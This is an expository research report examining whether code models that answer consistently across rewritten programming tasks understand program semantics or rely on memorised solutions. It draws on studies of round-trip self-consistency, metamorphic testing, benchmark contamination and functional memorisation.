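# Whether code models that stay consistent across rewritten tasks understand them or remember them

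## Programs, rewrites and the question of what a stable answer shows

A code model is a language model that people use to write, repair or explain programs, or to predict their output. Such models often answer equally well when someone rewords the task, renames the variables or restructures a loop. Some researchers read this stability as a sign that the model grasps what programs do. Others reply that a model could behave the same way if it had stored enough code and solutions during training. The difference between understanding and remembering matters most to people who give a model unpublished code, because stored solutions help least there.

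### Training and scoring a code model

Developers build a code model in stages. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model with openly available weights, Alibaba's Qwen team started with a general language model and continued training it on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from web pages and from GitHub code in 370 programming languages (Qwen, 2026). Training at this stage consists mainly of next-token prediction. The model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then raises the probability of the token that followed in the text, which doesn't require running any code.

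Later in training, the team fine-tuned the model on examples of good responses, some of which it had checked by running the code. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a program, a computer runs the program against unit tests (small checks that compare its output with an expected output), and the model earns a reward if the program passes. For part of this stage, the team generated the tests automatically and kept those on which independently written solutions agreed most. Both sides of the dispute can therefore find support in the training, since the model has processed an enormous number of published programs and has also received rewards for programs that behave correctly.

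Researchers score code models with a method much like the reward. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with tests. In HumanEval and MBPP, two older and very widely used benchmarks, the model must write short Python functions. In SWE-bench Verified, it must fix 500 real problems reported in open-source projects. The usual score is Pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt.

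### One function in four versions

The semantics of a program is the outputs and effects it produces for each input. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, write ⟦π⟧ for the function that a program π computes. Two programs have the same semantics if ⟦π₁⟧ = ⟦π₂⟧, even if their code is different.

This notion of meaning is narrower than the one in arguments over whether language models understand English, where some philosophers and linguists tie meaning to what a speaker intends. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, chose code because its semantics is precise and software can automatically rewrite a program while preserving its meaning. Compilers, which translate programs into a form that a machine can run, do this routinely.

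Take the task "Write a function that returns the sum of the even numbers in a list." A normal Python answer is:

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

The expression `n % 2` gives the remainder after division by two, which is zero for even numbers. For the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]` the function returns 6. Here it is with new variable names:

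```python
def sum_even(a):
    b = 0
    for c in a:
        if c % 2 == 0:
            b += c
    return b
```

The function itself keeps its name, since other code may call it by that name. In the next version a `while` loop, which counts through the positions in the list, replaces the `for` loop:

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(numbers):
        if numbers[i] % 2 == 0:
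            total += numbers[i]
        i += 1
    return total
```

Both changes are meaning-preserving rewrites: they alter the text and leave the required behaviour alone. Now change one word of the task, so that it asks for the sum of the *odd* numbers:

```python
def sum_odd(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 1:
            total += n
    return total
```

The right answer for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` is now 4, so this is a meaning-changing edit. Apart from the function's name, the program differs from the original by a single digit, whereas the renamed version differs on every line and does exactly the same thing. Rewrites are useful as an experiment because how similar two programs look need not match how similarly they behave.

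Two programs are equivalent only relative to some set of inputs. The `for` and `while` versions agree on every list of whole numbers, but the `while` version crashes on a stream of values that has no length, which a Python `for` loop can handle. Anyone who calls a rewrite meaning-preserving is therefore assuming a particular set of inputs, perhaps without noticing.

### What running the tests can establish

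The simplest way to compare two programs is to run both on the same input. One well-chosen input, such as `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, is enough to show that the even and odd versions differ. The list `[3, 2, 1, 2]` would not show this, because its even numbers and its odd numbers both add up to 4. A subtler case is a faulty function that adds only positive even numbers. It passes every test without negative numbers but fails on `[-2, 5]`.

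More tests narrow this gap but don't close it, because there are infinitely many lists. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes a given function. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) notes, when introducing a benchmark for equivalence checking, that passing a test suite shows identical behaviour only on the inputs in the suite.

On realistic tasks, many patches that pass the tests fail stricter checks. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed before, which lowered the leading system's score from 78.80% to 62.20%. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search for inputs on which patches by Claude Opus 4.8 behaved differently from the project's own fixes. The model's score on the same benchmark dropped from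 85.0% to 58.2%. Some of those differences may concern behaviour that the problem report left open, so the 26.8-point drop could overstate the number of real faults. Even so, an answer that still passes the tests after a task is rewritten may be wrong.

Proof is a stronger method that works for particular programs. Just before each pass through the loop, `total` in both the `for` and `while` versions equals the sum of the even numbers processed so far. This is true at the start, when `total` is 0 and neither program has processed anything. Each pass handles one more entry and adds it only if it is even, so the statement stays true. When the loops end, both programs have processed the whole list, so they return the same sum. This argument covers every list of whole numbers, which no number of tests can do.

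Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked five recent models for arguments of this kind in a form that software can check. They did so because a model may correctly judge two programs equivalent either by analysing what they do or because they look alike. Every model reached the right verdict on at least 66% of the tasks. Without feedback, the models produced acceptable proofs for between 36% and 94% of the tasks, depending on the model.

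### Three meanings of self-consistency, and accuracy

The literature uses "self-consistency" for three different things, and papers on one of them often cite papers on another.

Consistency under rewriting matters most here. A model has it if it gives equivalent answers to an original task and to meaning-preserving rewrites that someone else has made. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) gives a general form, taken from earlier work. If *p* and *q* are equivalent prompts and *g* gives the model's response, then *g(p)* and *g(q)* should be equivalent. In the running example, a model that predicts the output 6 for the original program should also predict 6 for the renamed version and the `while` version.

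Round-trip self-consistency concerns text the model has produced itself. The model writes `sum_even`, describes its program in English, and then writes a new program from that description alone. The two programs should behave alike. *Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced IdentityChain, a test built around this loop. Because no outsider supplies a rewrite, a model could do well at round-trip consistency and badly at consistency across tasks rewritten by others, or the reverse.

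The third use of "self-consistency" has little to do with the other two. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave the name to a method that samples many lines of reasoning for one unchanged question and takes a majority vote on the final answer. With 40 samples, the method raised the score of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school arithmetic problems. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) applied the vote to programs by running the candidates and choosing the one whose outputs agreed most with the others'. This raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from 30.8% to 41.2% on a benchmark of programming problems. Because this kind of self-consistency is a technique for raising scores, this report does not use the term in that sense unless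 noted.

None of the three is the same as accuracy. Suppose a model always overlooks negative numbers and writes the faulty function described above whether the task says "sum the even numbers", "add up the even entries" or "total all even values". It is perfectly consistent under rewriting, but every answer is wrong. It could also describe the faulty program faithfully and write it again from that description. Min and colleagues make the general point that a model stays self-consistent as long as it preserves the same error.

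The relation between agreement and error is lopsided, and Valentin and colleagues made it exact. Let *E* be the probability that a program sampled from the model gives the wrong output on a typical input, and let *I* be the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on that input. If the two differ, at least one of them is wrong. The chance that at least one of two programs is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so

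*I* ≤ 2*E*.

The same reasoning applies to rewrites. If a model errs with probability *E*₁ on the original task and *E*₂ on the rewritten one, its two answers disagree with probability at most *E*₁ + *E*₂. If each input has exactly one right output, disagreement therefore proves that at least one answer is wrong. But the answers can agree and still be wrong, since *I* can be zero even when *E* is 1. In tests of 16 models, disagreement among samples exposed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. On the remaining third or so, the samples showed no disagreement. Launer and colleagues, who used the vote as a training signal, also found "substantive agreement even on incorrect solutions".

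### Memorisation and contamination

Verbatim memorisation is the reproduction of training text word for word, or nearly so. A match alone does not establish it, because some text is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how readily a model produces training text with how readily it produces similar text from outside the training data. On Wikipedia passages, the open model OLMo 2 32B completed ten-token endings that were not in its training data about 24% as often as endings that were. The problem is worse with `sum_even`, because most programmers would write nearly the same four lines after `total = 0`, so a model's producing them too is little evidence of copying.

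Functional memorisation is the reproduction of the logic of a particular training example in different text. An example would be a model that had stored the `for` version from a web page and produced the `while` version when asked. A search for matching text could miss this. To exclude ordinary competence, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, also require that a closely similar model that did not train on the example fail to reproduce its behaviour. `sum_even` would almost certainly not meet this condition, since any competent code model can write it.

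Contamination means that benchmark tasks, their solutions or close variants of them are present in a model's training data. It comes in degrees, and *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) gives a scale for them. A training exercise that asks for "the total of all even integers in an array" would be functionally identical to the running example. One that also asks how many even numbers there are would be nearly identical, and a task with a different aim but the same core method would share its logic. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "soft contamination" for cases where the training data contains a differently worded item from which a model could learn to solve the test item. Filters that look for matching strings tend to miss such items.

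Di and colleagues exclude tasks as basic as computing a sum from their counts because such tasks recur throughout tutorials and textbooks. The training data of any current code model presumably includes `sum_even` many times, in many wordings. Because the task is so common, it is a good example for showing what a rewrite does, but a stable answer to it would be poor evidence of either understanding or memory.

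### The explanations that a stable answer leaves open

Researchers can test a code model by rewriting code without changing its meaning and comparing the model's results before and after, a technique software engineers call metamorphic testing. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) uses it to find out how much of a model's performance comes from understanding the semantics of code, and *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) uses the same technique to detect memorisation.

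Suppose a model predicts the right output for `sum_even`, for the renamed version and for the `while` version. It may have worked through what each program does to the list. It may have stored the solution to this very common exercise in a form general enough to survive new variable names and a new loop. Or it may have relied on something that both rewrites left unchanged, such as the function's name or the expression `% 2 == 0`. If the test lists held only positive numbers, the model could also be using the faulty rule about negative numbers undetected. A single model could do one of these things on familiar tasks and another on unfamiliar ones. All of them lead to the same three correct outputs, so the outputs alone cannot show which explanation is right. The dispute is about which explanations a stable answer leaves open and what further evidence would rule any of them out.

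## The view that consistency reflects a grasp of what programs do

Researchers who take stable answers as a sign of understanding often start with compilers. A compiler can rewrite a program without changing what it does because its designers built in the programming language's rules. Ahmed and colleagues asked whether a language model, which has no such rules built in and had only learned to fill in blanks in code, could still come to handle programs according to what they compute, as a compiler does.

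Supporters of this view also suggested how a model could learn what programs do. Programmers write for other programmers as well as for machines, so there is often just one natural way to write code for a given purpose. If what code does is this closely tied to how it is usually written, a model that learns the usual forms also learns something about what they do. It should then be able to handle code written in an unusual way, as long as the code does something familiar.

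### Restoring hidden operators in rewritten code

The experiment compared CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two small models trained to restore hidden tokens in published code, with RoBERTa, a similar model for ordinary English. The researchers hid one comparison operator in a Java function (`==`, `!=`, `<`, `>`, `<=` or `>=`) and asked each model to restore it. Then they rewrote the function and hid the operator again.

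They rewrote the functions in two ways. In a block swap, the two branches of an `if` statement trade places and the condition turns into its opposite:

```java
boolean sameAge(int x, int y) {
    if (x == y) { return true; } else { return false; }
}

boolean sameAge(int x, int y) {
    if (x != y) { return false; } else { return true; }
}
```

The right answer is `==` in the first version and `!=` in the second. A model that repeats its answer gets one of them wrong, so a block swap tests more than whether the answer stays the same. An operand swap exchanges the two sides of the comparison, so `x > y` becomes `y < x`.

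| Model | Rewrite | Original correct | Rewritten correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Block swap | 48.12% | 29.01% | 1.88% |
| CodeBERT | Block swap | 84.64% | 63.65% | 59.04% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Block swap | 87.97% | 68.34% | 65.19% |
| RoBERTa | Operand swap | 52.57% | 12.95% | 10.40% |
| CodeBERT | Operand swap | 93.47% | 87.97% | 86.83% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Operand swap | 95.32% | 92.14% | 90.66% |

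The researchers took the functions from a part of the dataset they had kept separate from the training portion. Guessing operators by how common each one is never scored above 38% in 1,000 simulated runs. RoBERTa restored about half of the original operators but almost never got both versions of a block swap right, so a general familiarity with text is not enough to do well on this test.

GraphCodeBERT's averages look less impressive when split by operator. An operand swap leaves `==` and `!=` unchanged, and these made up about 84% of the operand-swap cases. Where the right answer did change, GraphCodeBERT's accuracy fell from about 84% on the original code to 59% on the rewritten code. After block swaps, it restored about four fifths of the equality operators but only 23% of the others, down from 58% before the swap. It tended to choose `>` as the opposite of `<`, when the correct operator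 is `>=`. In a program that refuses entry to anyone with `age < 18`, that mistake would turn away eighteen-year-olds. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the rarity of `<=` and `>=` in the original code. That may well be right, but the semantic account was supposed to explain the model's performance by something more than frequency.

Other changes lowered accuracy less than a sceptic might expect. When the researchers gave local variables uninformative names, the share of block swaps with both answers right fell only from 65.19% to 64.64%. Moving the condition into a separate variable before the `if` statement lowered it to 52.52%. The researchers kept the function's name throughout, and a name like `sameAge` reveals the answer. However, GraphCodeBERT seems to have relied more on the code after the blank. Given only the next 50 tokens, it restored 82.05% of the original operators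 in the block-swap set, and adding the 50 tokens before the blank raised this by just three points.

These results are now dated, because Ahmed and colleagues limited their conclusion to models that fill in blanks. They wrote that they could not use their method to judge models that generate text from left to right, as current code models do.

### More rewrites than a store of texts could hold

The number of possible rewrites is another reason to doubt that memory explains stable answers. In `sum_even`, three names can change freely: `numbers`, `total` and `n`. With 1,000 candidate names and no name used twice, that makes 1,000 × 999 × 998 versions, or about 997 million. Each independent choice of form doubles the count. The loop can be a `for` or a `while`, the test can be `n % 2 == 0` or `0 == n % 2`, and the addition can be `total += n` or `total = total + n`. That makes nearly eight billion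 programs with the same behaviour. A function with six names has almost 10¹⁸ versions from renaming alone, while the training data of a model such as Qwen3-Coder-Next contains trillions of tokens. A model that handles versions picked at random cannot have seen more than a tiny fraction of them in training.

The number of possible rewrites rules out the idea that the model looks up each text it meets. It is much weaker evidence against a more compact kind of memory, because a few simple rules generate all eight billion programs. A model that had stored `sum_even` once and learned to disregard variable names would cover 997 million versions. This would be functional memorisation, and counting rewrites cannot exclude it. The count proves that a model that stays correct across random rewrites must abstract from the text to some degree, but not how far.

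Ahmed and colleagues could check part of this because they had access to the training data. In 54.97% of the block-swap cases, neither the original condition nor the rewritten one occurred in the training corpus. GraphCodeBERT restored both operators in 53.11% of those cases, which it could not have done by recalling the condition. Where both conditions did occur in the corpus, it succeeded 84.98% of the time. Familiarity may explain the 32-point gap, but common conditions may also be easier. When variables had uninformative names, the share of cases with neither condition in the corpus rose to 82.67%, and accuracy on them was slightly higher, at 59.64%. Renaming had probably moved many easy, common conditions into this unseen group.

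### From task to program and back

Min and colleagues examine cases where consistency fails. Writing a program from a description and describing a program are translations in opposite directions, so a model that grasps the meaning shared by the two texts should be able to go back and forth without changing it. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 wrote a correct program and described it correctly, but then failed to write an equivalent program from its own description. They took this as evidence that the model did not understand the meaning of either text.

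Their test, IdentityChain, runs as follows:

1. The model receives a specification, nl₀, such as "Return the sum of the even numbers in a list", and writes a program, pl₀.
2. It receives pl₀ without the specification and describes it in a new specification, nl₁.
3. It receives nl₁ without the program and writes a new program, pl₁.
4. A computer runs pl₀ and pl₁ on the same test inputs and compares their outputs. The chain then continues from pl₁.

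Let sem(*x*) stand for the meaning of a text *x*, whether it is English or code. A model is self-consistent with respect to nl₀ if, for every *i* from 0 upwards,

sem(plᵢ) = sem(nlᵢ₊₁) = sem(plᵢ₊₁).

Self-consistency does not require the first program to be correct. A model is *strongly* self-consistent if it also satisfies sem(nl₀) = sem(pl₀). A model that makes an error in the first program and preserves it through the whole chain is therefore self-consistent, but not strongly so.

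No computer can evaluate sem for an English sentence, and no chain can go on for ever. Min and colleagues therefore stop after a fixed number of steps and compare only the programs, by their Test Output Match:

TOM = number of matched outputs / total number of test cases.

Comparing outputs is stricter than checking whether both programs pass or fail. Suppose pl₀ adds only positive even numbers and pl₁ ignores the minus signs of even numbers. On `[1, 2, 3, 4]` both return 6, and on `[7]` both return 0. On `[-2, 5]` the right answer is −2, but pl₀ returns 0 and pl₁ returns 2. Both programs pass the first two tests and fail the third, so a pass/fail comparison would treat them as equivalent. Their TOM is only 2/3 because their outputs differ on the third test. If a program crashes, the comparison uses the full error message.

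The researchers also renamed every function `func` from the second step onwards, so that the model had only the body or the description to work from. Benchmark tasks use descriptive names such as `has_close_elements`, and a model could describe a function from its name without reading the body. A faulty first program would make this problem worse, because the name would not match what the body did.

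They ran five-step chains on HumanEvalPlus, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and on a checked set of 257 MBPP tasks. The paper lists the number of models as eleven, though its results table has thirteen rows. The figures below are for HumanEvalPlus and date from 2023 and early 2024.

| Model | Pass@1 | Strongly self-consistent, five steps | Self-consistent, one step | Self-consistent, five steps |
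|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarChat-Beta | 25.2% | 5.5% | 19.6% | 11.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8% | 40.5% | 56.4% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 63.8% | 84.0% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 81.0% | 59.5% | 81.0% | 68.1% |

StarChat-Beta, a small open model, had the largest relative falls. Its strong self-consistency over five steps was 78.0% lower than its Pass@1, and its self-consistency fell 43.8% between one step and five, from 19.6% of tasks to 11.0%. GPT-4's corresponding falls were 14.8% and 9.5%.

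Some decline is inevitable, because each step adds a condition and a broken chain cannot recover, so the size of the decline is more informative. If GPT-4 had lost 16% of its surviving chains at every step, as it did at the first, only about 42% would have lasted for five steps, but 76.1% did. Most of its failures came at the first round trip, and chains that survived it tended to stay consistent. The set-up makes this more likely, because the models always chose the most probable next token. Once a program or description came back word for word, everything after it would repeat too.

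The models' self-consistency also did not closely follow their accuracy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were only three points apart on Pass@1 but almost 26 points apart on five-step self-consistency. GPT-4-Turbo initially solved more tasks than GPT-4 but then failed more of them later in the chain.

A broken chain is less clear evidence of a lack of understanding than Min and colleagues suggest. It proves that some description or program in the chain changed the function's behaviour. But a person who understands a function may still describe it as "adds up the even numbers" and forget to mention what it does with an empty list. Min and colleagues' definition assumes that specifications are unambiguous, but a model's own summaries may not be. An isolated break could therefore come from poor wording, though that explanation is less plausible when breaks are frequent on short, simple functions.

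### Inconsistency in newer models

Models still drift in later round-trip tests. In *EVALOOOP* (2025), Fang, Ding and Xu tested 96 models on a version of MBPP with extra tests and ran each chain for ten loops. Pass@1 typically fell by 2.65 to 47.62 percentage points. A large Qwen3 model held up best, although OpenAI's o-series models and DeepSeek-V3 had written better programs at the first attempt.

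*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) sets a stricter condition than IdentityChain. It tests predictions about a program's execution and accepts one only if the reverse operation recovers the original input exactly. `sum_even` could not be a task there, because `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and `[6]` both give 6, so the result does not identify the input. Failures remained even when models were asked to reflect on their answers and correct them.

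In all these tests the model works on its own output. *MuCoCo* (Chua, Lwin and Soremekun, 2026) instead measures consistency when a tool rewrites the programs. The tool applies eleven kinds of meaning-preserving rewrite to the programs in four benchmarks. Lexical rewrites mostly rename things, sometimes to random strings such as `TYesQRBm`. Syntactic rewrites replace one construction with another, such as a `for` loop with a `while` loop. Logical rewrites change an expression without changing its value, such as writing `4 + 1` for `5`. The tool runs the benchmark's tests on each rewritten program before using it. It then counts a model as inconsistent if its answers to the original and rewritten versions behave differently on any test, even when both answers are wrong.

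Across seven models and almost 148,000 pairs of tasks, 14.82% of the pairs exposed an inconsistency. The rate was 21.22% for LLaMA-3.1, 18.15% for GPT-4o and 2.92% for GPT-5. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the best current models may well do better than GPT-5.

Lexical rewrites caused inconsistency most often, in 16.28% of pairs, against 13.91% for logical and 11.59% for syntactic ones. The mix of tasks accounts for part of that difference, since only lexical rewrites applied to code-writing tasks, which had the highest rate of all. But lexical rewrites also caused the most inconsistency when models had to predict a program's output, at 20.11%. This fits badly with the compiler analogy, because a compiler ignores what a variable's name means, whereas Chua and colleagues think the models depend on meaningful names.

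For a supporter of the semantic view, GPT-5's inconsistency rate of 2.92% is the most encouraging figure here, but it depends partly on the model's accuracy, which was 95.84%. Disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the error rates on the original and rewritten tasks. If GPT-5 erred about equally often on both, it could not have been inconsistent on much more than 8% of pairs, however it produced its answers. LLaMA-3.1, by contrast, was consistent on about 79% of pairs but accurate only half the time, so on more than a quarter of all pairs it must have failed in the same way twice.

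### From "inconsistency shows a lack" to "consistency shows a grasp"

Min and colleagues argue that a model that is not self-consistent lacks understanding, so a model that understands will be consistent. Inferring understanding from stable answers requires the converse, that a consistent model understands, which does not follow. Consistency can also come from memory, as when a tourist who has learned a French greeting by heart says it as smoothly as a fluent speaker.

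A footnote in their own paper supplies a counterexample. The definitions can start from a program instead of a specification. A model could answer every request for code with `sum_even`. If the chain starts from `sum_even`, this model describes the program and then, given the description, writes `sum_even` again. By the footnote's definition, the model is strongly self-consistent with respect to `sum_even`, even though it cannot write any other program.

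The formal definition also requires the description to have the same meaning as the program, which the footnote doesn't mention. The automated test doesn't check this because it compares only the programs' outputs, which would still match if the description had nothing to do with the program.

The case counts even more strongly against this view when the chain starts from specifications, as it did in the experiments. Whatever the task, the model's first program is `sum_even`, and so is every program after it. As long as the program gives the same output each time it runs, the outputs match at every step, and the model scores 100% for self-consistency over any number of steps, even though its Pass@1 would be close to zero. Self-consistency alone is therefore no evidence of understanding, however long the chain.

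Strong self-consistency across a whole benchmark does exclude this particular model, because the first program must be right for many different tasks. A defender of the semantic view could rely on that measure instead and concede little, but a larger version of the counterexample would also pass it. The imaginary model could have a table with one entry for each benchmark task, containing the specification and a correct program. It would look up the program for the specification, then the specification for the program, and so on round the loop. For HumanEvalPlus, the table would need 163 entries, because the researchers used one of the 164 tasks as an example in the prompt. The huge number of possible rewrites doesn't prevent this, because the model writes its own descriptions and can return to the stored wording each time.

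A model doesn't have that freedom when the rewrites come from outside, so consistency under rewriting is better evidence than round-trip self-consistency. The evidence is stronger still when the rewrite changes the right answer. A model that always restores `==`, much as the other model always writes `sum_even`, would never get both halves of a block swap right. EMPICA, a framework for testing code models, also includes edits that change what a program does. Other researchers look for traces of a program's values in a model's internal states.

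### An algorithm that no training text contained

A result from November 2026 contradicts the general form of some sceptics' claim that real code models are not so different from the hypothetical table of stored answers. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. Given a set of towns and the cost of each possible road between them, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest choice of roads that connects every town. A linear-time algorithm finds it in time proportional to the size of the network, and a deterministic one makes no random choices.

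The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best earlier deterministic algorithm missed linear time by a factor of α(*n*), the inverse of the Ackermann function. This factor grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network anyone could build. An algorithm that used random choices had already reached linear time. Aaronson quotes the three researchers as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically the model 6.2 Astra, with very little intellectual help from people. The researchers checked the work, then simplified and clarified it.

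Nobody had found such an algorithm before, so the model had no finished solution to recall. It may have combined techniques from its training data, as human researchers combine techniques they have learned, but combining them into a correct new algorithm is different from retrieving one. Models can therefore produce algorithms that were not in their training data.

The result does not show how a model reached any particular benchmark answer. A mathematician who could derive the quadratic formula will normally just remember it, and a model that can work out a new algorithm may still recall `sum_even`. To find out whether a model reasoned its way to a given answer, researchers need evidence about that answer, starting with whether the task or its solution was in the training data.

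## The view that consistency can come from memory

A sceptic can argue that a model doesn't need to store eight billion versions of `sum_even`, because one stored procedure could cover them all. To answer a reworded task, the model must recognise the task and write out the procedure with the names and loops the prompt requires. Language models are good at both, because their training data is full of paraphrases and translations. Neither step requires a model to work out what the program does. If this is right, rewording a task mainly tests how well a model recognises tasks from its training data, and a model could score highly from memory alone.

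Even word-for-word recall seems to rely partly on a model's general language ability. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia, a family of small open models, on data with new English passages inserted. They then disturbed the internal states a model had computed from the prompt and checked which words of a memorised passage changed. Only some of the words depended on those states, which encoded general features of the text. The model filled in the rest as it would in any other text. Checkpoints from later in training, which were better models, also memorised longer passages. Pythia is old and small, but the result is some evidence against treating memory as a separate store that a model uses only when its general ability fails.

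### Synthesis, retrieval and recitation

In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) distinguish three ways a model could produce a well-known algorithm. In recitation, it reproduces a stored sequence of tokens almost word for word. In retrieval, it rebuilds a correct program from what it has stored about the algorithm's structure, possibly in a form absent from its training data. In synthesis, it derives the program from the problem statement by reasoning.

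People who hold this view expect recitation, retrieval and synthesis to fail differently. Recitation breaks down as soon as the expected text is missing, so a model that could only recite might produce the `for` version of `sum_even` from some tutorial even if asked to use a `while` loop. Retrieval gets worse as a prompt moves away from the forms that are common in training data. Synthesis may fail on new problems. A model that retrieves would therefore pass most tests of renaming and rewording, so a stable answer is evidence only against recitation.

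Their benchmark, AlgoREval, focuses on retrieval. Its 599 tasks cover 77 textbook algorithms in seven programming languages. The researchers picked algorithms so widely published that they almost certainly appeared in every model's training data. Each prompt names the algorithm and gives a test input, and a model passes if its program prints exactly the expected output. The researchers tested 13 open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and two OpenAI models of undisclosed size.

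The paper reports an average pass rate of 41.2% for all 15 models, but this matches the average of the 13 open models in its results table. With the OpenAI models included, the average is about 45.5%. Scores ranged from 12.9% for CodeLlama-34B to 88.0% for gpt-oss-20B, and model size was a poor predictor of score. All 15 models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

The pass rate also depended on how the task presented its data. Suppose a program has to process a network of three towns, numbered 0 to 2, with roads from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. An edge list names the roads, and an adjacency matrix has a row and a column for each town, with a 1 wherever a road joins two of them:

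```python
edges  = [(0, 1), (1, 2)]

matrix = [[0, 1, 0],
          [1, 0, 1],
          [0, 1, 0]]
```

An edge list and a matrix can describe the same network. Yet when the input changed from an edge list to a matrix, pass rates for the same model and algorithm fell by more than ten points. Maveli and colleagues take this as a sign that the model retrieves solutions tied to a familiar form, but the matrix version may simply be harder to program.

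If sceptics treat a stable answer as compatible with memory and an unstable answer as a symptom of it, no result of a rewriting test could count against memory. Their view needs another kind of evidence, and AlgoREval supplies only a little. Maveli and colleagues compared programs that different models had written for the same task. The texts had an average similarity of only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no two were identical, but 80% of the pairs used the same underlying approach. The researchers interpret this as a sign of retrieval, in which the models recall the same algorithm but word it differently. But the prompts named the algorithm, so any competent programmer would be expected to use the same approach. The researchers also compared the programs with each other and not with the training data, so the differences in wording don't rule out that each model recited a different web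 page.

Two of their other experiments fit poorly with the idea that these models rely mostly on recall. In one, the researchers added up to 80 lines of a working implementation from GitHub to the prompt for most of the tasks. If the models had failed because they couldn't remember the algorithm, this should have fixed many of the failures. The open models' average barely changed, from 41.2% to 40.9%, although it rose from 12.9% to 16.9% on the 219 hardest tasks.

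In the other experiment, the researchers independently varied the names and specifications of six more graph algorithms. gpt-oss-20B wrote a correct program 85–92% of the time when the specification was right, even if the prompt gave a false or invented name. Then they swapped one decision rule in the specification and kept the real name. Only 13% of the programs still computed the original algorithm, and after a heavier change none did. A model that used the name to recall a stored program would have kept producing the original. Almost all of the 13% came from one algorithm, transitive reduction, which removes redundant links from a network. For that algorithm, 75% of the programs still computed the original, so recall may have overridden the instruction. However, the scoring checked the programs only against the original algorithm, so a low score does not prove that they followed the altered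 rule correctly.

Maveli and colleagues concede that researchers cannot fully separate retrieval from synthesis without evidence about which training examples influenced an answer, or a task on which retrieval and synthesis would lead to different programs.

### Stored logic in new code

Meeus and colleagues came closer to such evidence because they could compare a model that had trained on a particular function with a very similar model that had not. The exposed model was the version from after a late stage of training, and the unexposed model was the version from before it. They made this comparison for OLMo 3, an open model in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and for two older models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder.

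For each function, both models received the beginning of the original: its signature (the line with the function's name and inputs) and the code before it in the same file, up to 250 tokens. Each model then wrote the body. Let *x* be the function from the training data, *y*₁ the exposed model's version and *y*₀ the unexposed model's. The researchers count *x* as functionally memorised if three conditions hold:

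1. *F*(*x*, *y*₁) ≥ 0.8. The exposed model's function behaves like the original.
2. *T*(*x*, *y*₁) < 0.75. Its text is not close to the original.
3. *F*(*x*, *y*₀) < 0.8. The unexposed model's function does not behave like the original.

*T* is BLEU, a standard score between 0 and 1 for how many short sequences of tokens two texts share. *F* is the functional similarity:

*F*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*N*) · Σₖ 1[Exec(*x*, *I*ₖ) = Exec(*y*, *I*ₖ)]

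Here *I*₁ to *I*ₙ, with *n* = *N*, are different inputs, and Exec is all the observable behaviour of the function on one of them: the value it returns, any error, any file it writes, and any change to its data. The bracket is 1 if the two functions behave identically and 0 if they don't, so *F* is the share of inputs on which they agree. *F* resembles the Test Output Match in IdentityChain but compares more kinds of behaviour.

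Published functions rarely run on their own, because they depend on other files, databases or websites. The researchers had a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, build a working environment for each function and design ten inputs. They accepted the agent's work only if the original function ran on at least eight of the inputs, those inputs exercised at least 80% of its lines, and they produced at least two different outcomes. About 90% of the functions met this standard.

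One of the functions calculated a sales commission for three Bulgarian cities. In Varna, the rate was 4.5% on sales up to 500, 7.5% up to 1,000, 10% up to 10,000 and 13% beyond that. The original stored thresholds and rates in pairs and searched them with a loop. Given only the signature, which mentions no city, the exposed model wrote a function for the same three cities with the same thresholds and the same four rates for Varna, but with a chain of `if` statements instead of a loop. The two functions agreed on 80% of the inputs, but their BLEU score was only 0.26. The unexposed model invented flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston. Nobody could work out Varna's rates from the signature, so the exposed model must have stored them.

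The share of functions that met all three conditions varied with the model and the programming language. It was 1.0–3.4% for the larger OLMo 3 model, 0.7–2.8% for the smaller one, and 0.3–0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder. Text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged. About two thirds of the functions that text comparison did flag did not behave like the original.

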